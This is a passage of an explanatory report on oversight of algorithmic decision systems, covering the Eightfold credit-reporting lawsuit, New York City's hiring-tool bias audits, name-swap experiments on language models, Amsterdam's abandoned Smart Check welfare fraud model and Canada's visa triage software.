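A score that ranks applicants and calls one an "introvert" seems to meet the first two conditions. Eightfold disputes the third. When it asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, it said it makes software that employers build into their own systems and use internally, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It argues that the act does not cover software that analyses information applicants provided themselves.

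An earlier case gives Eightfold some support. LinkedIn let employers search for people who had worked at the same company as an applicant, without telling the applicant. In 2015 a judge in the same federal district held that the search results were not consumer reports (Mintz 2015). The judge reasoned partly that users had given LinkedIn the information so that others could see it, and that the search only helped employers find people to ask for a reference. Eightfold's score goes further because it rates the applicant's suitability.

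Where Eightfold gets its data could decide the case against it. If its software reads only the CV and the job advertisement, the employer is arguably using a tool to study its own files, but Eightfold looks much more like a credit agency if it adds information it collected elsewhere. The plaintiffs say it holds data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government, but they have not yet had the chance to prove this.

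In October 2024 the CFPB published a circular warning that hiring scores from outside companies could be consumer reports, which supported much of the plaintiffs' argument. The bureau later withdrew it, along with its circulars on refusal notices.

Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to federal court on 2 March 2026, according to AI CERTs. No ruling on its request for dismissal has been reported, so whether a match score is a consumer report remains undecided.

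Chang suggests that the plaintiffs' lawyers, who include a former head of the EEOC, chose to argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency because Eightfold only makes recommendations to recruiters, which makes it harder to call the company an agent. The two theories cover different vendors. A company that grades CVs without adding outside data might be an employer's agent but not a consumer reporting agency, while the reverse might be true of one that sells background files without ranking anyone.

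### What each suit could win

Neither lawsuit requires an applicant to have known about the software when they applied, but the possible benefits differ.

| | Workday | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiffs must prove | The tools put a protected group at a disadvantage | Match scores are consumer reports, and Eightfold broke the rules on them |
| Who could benefit | Members of that group whom the tools scored | People whose scores Eightfold supplied to employers, whatever their race, age or sex |
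| Money | Compensation, probably only for people who can show they were qualified | $100 to $1,000 each for wilful violations, without proof of a lost job |
| Future applicants | A court order to change the tools | Notice, access to the report and a chance to correct it |

Someone who missed the March 2026 deadline cannot easily join the age-discrimination collective, but might belong to one of the proposed classes without signing up. If the plaintiffs win an order to change the tools, it would also protect future applicants who never hear of the case, but it would not tell them how Workday had graded their applications.

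The Eightfold plaintiffs could win money more easily, because they don't have to show who deserved the job. They would still have to prove that the company broke the law wilfully. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a company does not wilfully break the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of it. Eightfold could therefore lose on the meaning of "consumer report" and still argue that its own reading was reasonable. In a 2021 credit reporting case, the Court refused damages to people whose misleading files had never gone to anyone. An applicant whose profile no employer received would probably have the same problem.

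A win against Eightfold would mainly help people who apply afterwards. They would learn about the report when the employer asked for permission, and they would see it before being rejected. Some might click through the request without reading it, and an employer can usually reject anyone who refuses. Applicants who asked Eightfold directly might not get the score, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" from the files they disclose. They would have to rely on the employer's copy.

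An applicant could also correct a wrong job title and ask for a new score. But like Louis with her tenant score, the applicant could not dispute how the software weighs career breaks or older qualifications. Challenging those weights would take a discrimination claim like Mobley's, or a test of the tool across many applicants, such as the published audits that New York City requires.

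## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) in *Null Compliance*. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and, after two delays, began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year and publish a summary. Applicants can therefore see figures that they would otherwise have to sue to get. The audits do not have to cover age or disability, which are at issue in the Workday case.

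### What employers must do

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", which uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to make a prediction about people or sort them into groups, and which "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that screening applicants counts even if a person makes the final choice. Searching a CV database for people to invite does not count. The job must be based in a New York office at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to one.

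Employers that use such a tool have three main duties:

- They must obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor no more than a year before using the tool.
- They must publish a summary that includes the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rates, the impact ratios (each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate) and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.
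- They must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that they use it and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses.

The notice requirement protects applicants less than it appears to. An employer can post one general statement on the careers section of its website and, ten business days later, use the tool for any job it advertises. The tool may then score people the day they apply. Employers must notify only city residents, so a New Jersey commuter who applies for a job in Manhattan has no right to notice.

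The notice must also explain how to ask for an alternative selection process or an adjustment. The law firm DLA Piper calls this a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires an alternative. Applicants with other objections to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

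Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so the total penalty is uncertain. At one violation a day, the maximum is $547,500 a year. Applicants cannot sue under the law, and employers do not have to act on a poor audit result. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The city's Commission on Human Rights, a separate body, handles those complaints.

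### How employers can place themselves outside the law

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by a person or based on other evidence.

Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring software and neither uses it to overrule its recruiters. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on a recruiter's reading of the CV and 30% on a phone call. The second gives the score 30% and the recruiter's reading 40%. The law covers only the first employer, because its score counts for more than any other single factor. The second does not have to get an audit or notify applicants, although the same software scores them. If its recruiters read the highest-scoring CVs first and never reach the rest, the score matters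 far more than its official 30%.

Each employer decides for itself which description fits, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may not have known about the law, may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students could not find it. An employer could also have commissioned an audit and withheld the result. The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that didn't, a situation they called "null compliance".

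Some employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a discrimination claim, which might cost more than the city's fine. Published ratios may therefore be higher than those for hiring software in general. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. They suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them may explain this high share.

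### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on this because the city keeps no central register of audits. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old one could not compare them.

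More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Most ratios were higher, as noted earlier, but each audit reports several: for men and women, for each racial group and for combinations such as Asian women. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had passed at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest followed no clear pattern.

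These figures cover only applicants whose sex and race the auditor knew, and 83% of audits lacked this information for some people. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete records. The auditing company BABL AI recorded that a tool from Eightfold, the vendor in the Kistler lawsuit, had "passed" various standards in audits that lacked this information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that described a tool as having failed.

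Missing demographic data can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 men (50%) and 450 of 1,000 women (45%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.90. Another 1,000 applicants did not state their sex, and the auditor left them out. If half of them are women, the true ratio also depends on how the tool treated those 500 women and 500 men.

If the tool passed 250 of the men (50%) and 150 of the women (30%), the totals become 750 of 1,500 men (50%) and 600 of 1,500 women (40%), and the ratio is exactly 0.80. If one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would be below the four-fifths threshold. The table shows how the result changes with the number of people who did not answer, assuming that half are women and that the men among them pass at 50%.

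| Applicants who did not state their sex | Pass rate among the unrecorded women that would bring the ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 200 | None: the ratio stays above 0.8 even if all of them fail |
| 500 | Under 20% |
| 1,000 | Under 30% |
| 2,000 | Under 35% |
| 5,000 | Under 38% |

The published ratio is fairly reliable if 200 records are missing, but it is weak evidence if 5,000 are, because a pass rate of 37% among the unrecorded women would then be enough to overturn it.

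Gerchick and colleagues made a more extreme assumption for each group, that everyone with missing information belonged to it and that the tool had passed either all of them or none. In the example, the ratio for women could then lie anywhere between 0.45 and 1.45. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that people with missing information had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. The 70% figure is a worst case that is unlikely in practice, but the researchers' reading of other studies suggested that the second assumption was unrealistic too.

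The city does not let auditors guess an applicant's sex or race from a name. This avoids wrong guesses, but leaves auditors with only the records applicants chose to complete. Employers must publish how many people are missing from the calculation, but not how many of them passed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding that figure. In the example, if readers knew that 400 of the 1,000 unrecorded applicants had passed, they could work out that, assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio would be below 0.8 only if fewer than 150 women and more than 250 men had passed.

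An auditor may also pool applicants from many employers that use the same tool, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. A company that supplied 200 of the 100,000 applicants in a pool can therefore publish a ratio that barely reflects its own hiring. The pymetrics data had the same weakness, because disparate impact in some positions did not show in the overall ratio.

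Readers often cannot tell how much of an employer's own data went into its audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same underlying analysis. The reports did not explain why. This may be legal, but an applicant comparing the four employers would wrongly think they were looking at four separate tests.

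If an employer has too few real records, the city lets its auditor design test data to use instead. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated fake scores with a random number function, and another report's test data had equal selection rates for every group. Random scores favour no group on average, so an audit based on them would look fair regardless of how the tool treats real people.

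The last problem is that, for tools that score applicants, the law bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score in the sample. Few employers interview exactly the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the interview rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting differences along the whole range of scores, together with the pass marks that employers use.

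### The state's review of the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's first two years of enforcement, to June 2025. The review, published in December 2025, called the system "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations but received only two about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

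The complaint system did not work well. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe one caller who was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city's guidance also asks people to give the tool's name and type. Applicants who received no notice, which is itself a violation, are the least likely to know either. Two complaints in two years are therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

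The department had also checked 32 companies, using lists of published audits compiled by university researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted results. The department had not used its own formal investigation workbook or asked the city's technology office for advice.

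No court or agency has confirmed the 17 cases. The review also covered only companies that had published something, so it missed employers that published nothing, including any that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them. To find them, the department would have to ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the results. Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

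The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits.

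Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) after Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies in April to reassess their compliance. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that by November the department had more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

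Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, The Chief reported in October 2026 in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. City Council members also want a new office that would take online complaints about AI, run public outreach and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. More staff could help the department check the audits it already knows about. But neither the new leadership nor the proposed office would by itself change the definition that lets an employer decide its tool is outside the law. The department's page on the law still refers applicants and employers to the original rule.

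### Experiments with identical CVs

Outside researchers can test some software without an employer's help by sending it matched CVs, much as Bowen and colleagues did with mortgage applications. Economists first used the method on human recruiters. In an experiment Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, CVs with typically white names received about 50% more calls from employers than the same CVs with typically Black names. Researchers now send such CVs to general-purpose language models, which employers can also use to screen applications.

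*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports one of the larger experiments, which covered more than a dozen models and 24,024 job postings. For each posting, the researchers gave every model a pair of CVs, one with a Black-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name. The test for sex bias used 48,048 pairs because they ran it once with white-sounding names and once with Black-sounding names. They measured how much each model's rate of recommending callbacks differed between the groups.

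Testing many pairs matters because the differences may be small. Suppose a model calls back only the white applicant in 600 of the 24,024 pairs, only the Black applicant in 360, and treats the two alike in the rest. The gap is 240 pairs, or 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. A company with 200 applicants could not detect such a gap in its own records, but many people could miss out on an interview if thousands of employers used the model.

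Experiments have produced conflicting results on which applicants AI models disadvantage. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) tested models on about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications and gave Black men lower scores, which could change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. In Karvonen and Marks's 2025 hiring experiment, models also favoured women over men, but they favoured Black applicants over white ones. These gaps reached up to 12% once the researchers added details such as a company description and an instruction to pick only the best applicants. The newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no reliable racial gap.

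Some of this disagreement comes from the models, which companies replace often. The task also matters, since a model that accepts almost everyone can rarely treat two similar people differently. A model told to choose the best tenth must separate nearly equal CVs, and a name can then decide which one it picks.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also included CVs with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified CV for a fraud-related job lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A Claude model scored a strong CV for a human resources job higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Comparing only men with women might have missed both effects. Other effects applied to only one group, as when a DeepSeek model raised scores for female names on the human resources CV but not for male ones. With so many combinations of model, job and CV, some differences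 will appear by chance, and a result for one job may not hold for another.

### What each kind of audit can detect

An experiment that changes only the name on a CV can show that the name caused a difference in scores, but it can miss discrimination that works through other details. Suppose 40% of women and 10% of men who apply for a job have taken a career break, and the software passes 60% of applicants without a break and 10% of those with one. It will pass 40% of the women and 55% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.73. The experiment would find no difference, because CVs that differ only in name would receive the same score. An audit of real applicants would find the gap, though it would not show whether career breaks are a fair reason to reject someone.

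Hiring software can also be biased when its published impact ratio is 1.0. For example, the women applying for a job may be better qualified than the men, so that 60% of them would pass if the software could not see their names. If the software marks down female names and passes only 50% of the women, the same rate as for men, the ratio is 1.0, but swapping the names would reveal the penalty.

Outside researchers can also test only the software they have access to. Anyone can buy access to a general-purpose language model, but not to Workday's grading feature with a particular employer's settings. Even when an employer uses the same language model as the researchers, it may give the model different instructions. Name tests also don't measure how well a model chooses staff, since a model that gave every CV the same score would pass perfectly.

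An auditor working with the employer could combine the two methods by putting pairs of CVs through the real tool, with the employer's instructions and pass mark. Local Law 144 sets only minimum requirements, so an auditor may add this test. But the employer would have to agree to a longer audit, and publishing a bad result could expose it to a lawsuit.

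## Amsterdam's test of a fraud model on welfare applicants

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Before using it on live cases, the city measured how often the model and city caseworkers wrongly flagged people from different groups. New York's law, by contrast, requires employers to test a hiring tool but not the recruiters whose work it takes over. Amsterdam abandoned the project in November 2023, after a trial on real applicants.

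The city let journalists from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examine the system. Their main article is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

### Why the city wanted a model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass a suspicious application to investigators. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. The city may then refuse the application, reduce the payment or ask for corrected paperwork, and the money can arrive late. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

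The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. It expected to keep up to 125 residents a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the aim, because people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities adopted a self-learning model in 2013 to identify childcare benefit applicants who seemed likely to submit inaccurate claims. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

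### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its basic form, which for 15 characteristics is:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here p is the predicted probability that an application deserves investigation, and β₀ is a starting value. Each f works as a table that converts one characteristic, x, into points. For yes-or-no predictions, g is normally the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

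Suppose the starting value is 0.1. An applicant gets 0.4 points for having received welfare before, −0.3 for their assets and 0.2 for the number of addresses on file, and the other characteristics cancel out. The total of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications with scores above 0.56, so it would flag this one. Without the points for addresses, the score would have been 0.55 and Smart Check would not have flagged the application. Staff can read each characteristic's effect directly from the model, whereas the Shapley method used for more complex lending models has to divide joint effects among characteristics.

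The 15 characteristics did not include gender, nationality or age, and the designers avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnic background. Other characteristics can still act as stand-ins for these traits. For example, if recent migrants move more often, a model that penalises applicants for having had many addresses will flag a larger share of migrants. A clear explanation of an applicant's score will not show this disparity.

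The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases, so the data had no labels for people they hadn't investigated, a problem known as selective labels. The city also acknowledged that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" differently. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

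According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

### Four ways to measure a wrong flag

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

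These comparisons depend on the definition of "wrongly flagged". In the figures Lighthouse Reports published for the first model, the comparison between applicants with and without Dutch nationality changes with the definition.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
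| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongful flag rate (share of applicants with nothing wrong whom the model flagged) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly and thought the second measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, which counted wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group. They were 70% more likely by the wrongful flag rate, which counts only applicants with nothing wrong in their files. The measures differ because, as the figures imply, 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing wrong in their files, compared with 40% of non-Dutch applicants. Applicants whose papers are in order have most reason to care about the wrongful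 flag rate, so the city's choice understated the gap they faced.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which public bodies rarely do before replacing a human process with a model. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports judged the model's bias against vulnerable groups to be worse overall than the caseworkers'.

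### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. It used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others in training without changing their labels. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula, which comes from the researchers Kamiran and Calders:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

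The numerator is the share of cases that would belong to a group and carry a label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 investigations, 400 of non-Western applicants and 600 of Western applicants, and half of the 1,000 cases are labeled "investigation-worthy".

| Group and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
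| Non-Western, worthy | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |
| Western, worthy | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worthy | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |

After weighting, half of the cases in each group count as investigation-worthy. Amsterdam likewise gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among investigation-worthy cases, and did the reverse for the other cases.

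In a simple model that includes group membership, Ionescu and colleagues show that training on the weighted data lowers every score in the group with more labelled cases and raises every score in the other group. In their example, a non-Western applicant who scored 0.62 would drop to 0.47 and no longer be flagged. A Western applicant who scored 0.50 would rise to 0.60 and be flagged, although nothing in their file had changed.

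They tested this on 3,000 simulated datasets. When a minority group had fewer true cases than the majority, reweighting raised the share of its members the model flagged from 4.7% to 6.4%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift. The simulations concern health care, where being flagged usually leads to help, but in a fraud check more flags mean more investigations.

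The correction seemed to work in Amsterdam's tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city had not checked parents, and the journalists found this gap later.

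Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wrote to officials before the pilot to warn that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Those biases would be hard to detect because these groups contain fewer people to compare.

### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications with problems. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

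The city's account is more favourable than the journalists'. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' findings are easier to check because they published their calculations and the underlying figures. But Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no human results from the same months for comparison. The Pulitzer Center article instead says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model.

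The city may have called the bias analysis inconclusive because the pilot was too small. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more women than men, the z-value would be 1.4, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 160 men and 195 women, the relative gap would be the same, but the z-value would be 2.1, just above the usual cut-off. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias, but it cannot reliably confirm or rule out a moderate one.

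### Why the correction did not hold

Lighthouse Reports traced part of the failure to the training data. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, so the model scored ordinary applicants too high. A score of 0.56 means a 56% chance of a problem if half of all cases have one, but only about a 9% chance if 7% do. The city could have dealt with this by raising the threshold for a flag.

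The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain, and the journalists did not identify a cause. One possibility is that the city's fairness measure depends on how common problems are. Suppose a model wrongly flags 14% of all applicants in each group, and that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants have nothing wrong, as in the first tests. The model then flags 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing wrong and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. If 93% of new applicants in both groups have nothing wrong and these rates stay the same, the same model will wrongly flag about 25% of all Dutch applicants and 33% of all non-Dutch ones, so the groups will no longer be equal by the city's measure.

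In this example the burden falls on non-Dutch applicants again, but in the pilot it fell on Dutch nationals, so something else must have contributed. Smart Check did not use nationality, so reweighting could only change the points for characteristics that were more common in one group. For example, if old files from non-Western applicants often listed several addresses, reweighting might reduce the points for having several addresses. That would help every applicant who had moved often, and the lower score would no longer balance the groups if new applicants had a different pattern of moves. Ionescu and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that corrections are less predictable when a model does not use group membership.

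Reducing bias on one measure can also increase it on another. Lighthouse Reports found that as the gap between groups in wrong flags narrowed, the gap in how often a flag was mistaken grew.

The way the journalists learned this could also serve as a safeguard. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents under public records law, and the city supplied them. The GDPR barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The results covered eight demographic categories, before and after reweighting.

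The arrangement has weaknesses, since the journalists had to trust the totals and the city could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the conclusions. Such outside checks are still unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector AI systems in use.

### The Participation Council and the decision to stop

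Amsterdam consulted people on welfare before the model affected anyone. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first discussed the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate. It also objected to using age as a sign of risk. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that "everyone was against it."

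The 3% figure roughly agrees with the city's own. If caseworkers flagged 7% of people and investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of those cases, then investigators confirmed problems for less than 3.5% of people. The true share could be higher, since caseworkers may have missed some problems. The 3.5% figure includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

A low rate of applications with problems strengthens the council's argument. If 30 of 1,000 applications have a problem, and a model catches 20 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the other 970, it would flag 117 people, 97 of whom (83%) would have nothing wrong. The council was objecting to automated profiling of personal data, which a caseworker reading a form does not do on the same scale. The city would therefore not answer the objection by replying that its caseworkers already looked at every application and that the model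 would not subject more people to a first check.

The city removed age and other variables from the model but went ahead with the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have accepted the idea, because its members feared another scandal.

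After the pilot, de Koning and others on the team wanted to continue testing, perhaps for 12 months. They could argue that they had found the problems early and knew how to fix at least the threshold. But de Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. De Zwart advised stopping, because the city had not shown that the model was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

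Campaigners and researchers disagree about how far to generalise from such failures. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. In June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on government risk profiling. *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* (van Trigt, 2026) reports the call and notes that there is little evidence such systems work. Hilde Weerts, a researcher in algorithmic fairness, finds the question of a ban difficult. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she argues that preventing fraud might be better than adjusting a model afterwards.

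### Protections that applicants did not have to trigger

Almost every safeguard in the earlier cases depended on an applicant asking a question, filing a complaint or suing. In Amsterdam, people who had never heard of Smart Check benefited from four protections that others initiated.

| Protection | What it did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Bias tests | Found the first model's bias before it affected anyone, and the reversed bias during the pilot | Did not cover parents, and the pilot was too small for firm conclusions |
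| Public register | Told anyone who looked which kinds of data the model used and what happened after a flag | Applicants had to know about it |
| Participation Council | Got age and other variables removed | Could only advise |
| Power to stop | Ended the trial after nearly 1,600 applications | Depended on the alderman's judgement |

The register could also mislead readers. In it, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it identified applications worth investigating better than employees could. Both claims came from tests before the pilot. The entry still includes them, though it now lists the algorithm as out of use.

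The most important safeguard was the city's power to stop using the model. Officials had made fairness a condition of continuing, whereas a New York employer can publish a poor audit and keep using its tool. The city also assessed the impact on privacy and human rights before the pilot (Canada uses a similar assessment for its visa triage). None of these protections helped anyone the model had already wrongly flagged, who might still have had to hand over bank statements and wait for a payment.

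### Back to the caseworkers

After the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to doing the screening. According to the city's own figures, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that ending the pilot was also a decision in favour of a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

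One argument for treating the model and caseworkers differently is that a model applies the same bias to every application, while caseworkers vary. An applicant may also find it easier to argue with a person. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". However, the city could test a new version of the model on old files before using it, and it has no comparable way to test how caseworkers would respond to changed instructions.

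De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A City of Amsterdam briefing note describes a plan to treat applications as requests for help, after years of emphasis on checking, and says this change will take time. Amsterdam also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

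## Canada's triage of visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to pick out visitor visa applications that look safe, whereas Amsterdam's model picked out welfare applications that looked suspicious. The software approves part of each safe-looking application and sorts the other applications into queues for officers. Only an officer can refuse anyone, so IRCC rates the system's effect on applicants' rights as little or none.

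### How the sorting works

An applicant for a visitor visa has to pass two tests. Eligibility includes whether the person has enough money for the trip and will go home afterwards. Admissibility covers security and criminal checks. The software makes only positive findings on eligibility and none on admissibility.

IRCC tried the system on applications from China in 2017, adopted it there in 2018 and began a pilot in India the same year. In January 2022 it extended the system to every visitor visa application from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes the design, using internal documents that IRCC released under access-to-information law.

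The system applies two sets of rules. Officers write the first, which sends complicated cases straight to an officer. The second comes from a decision tree, a machine-learning method that splits past applications into smaller and smaller groups, one characteristic at a time. The software tries millions of combinations of characteristics to find groups in which officers almost always reached the same result.

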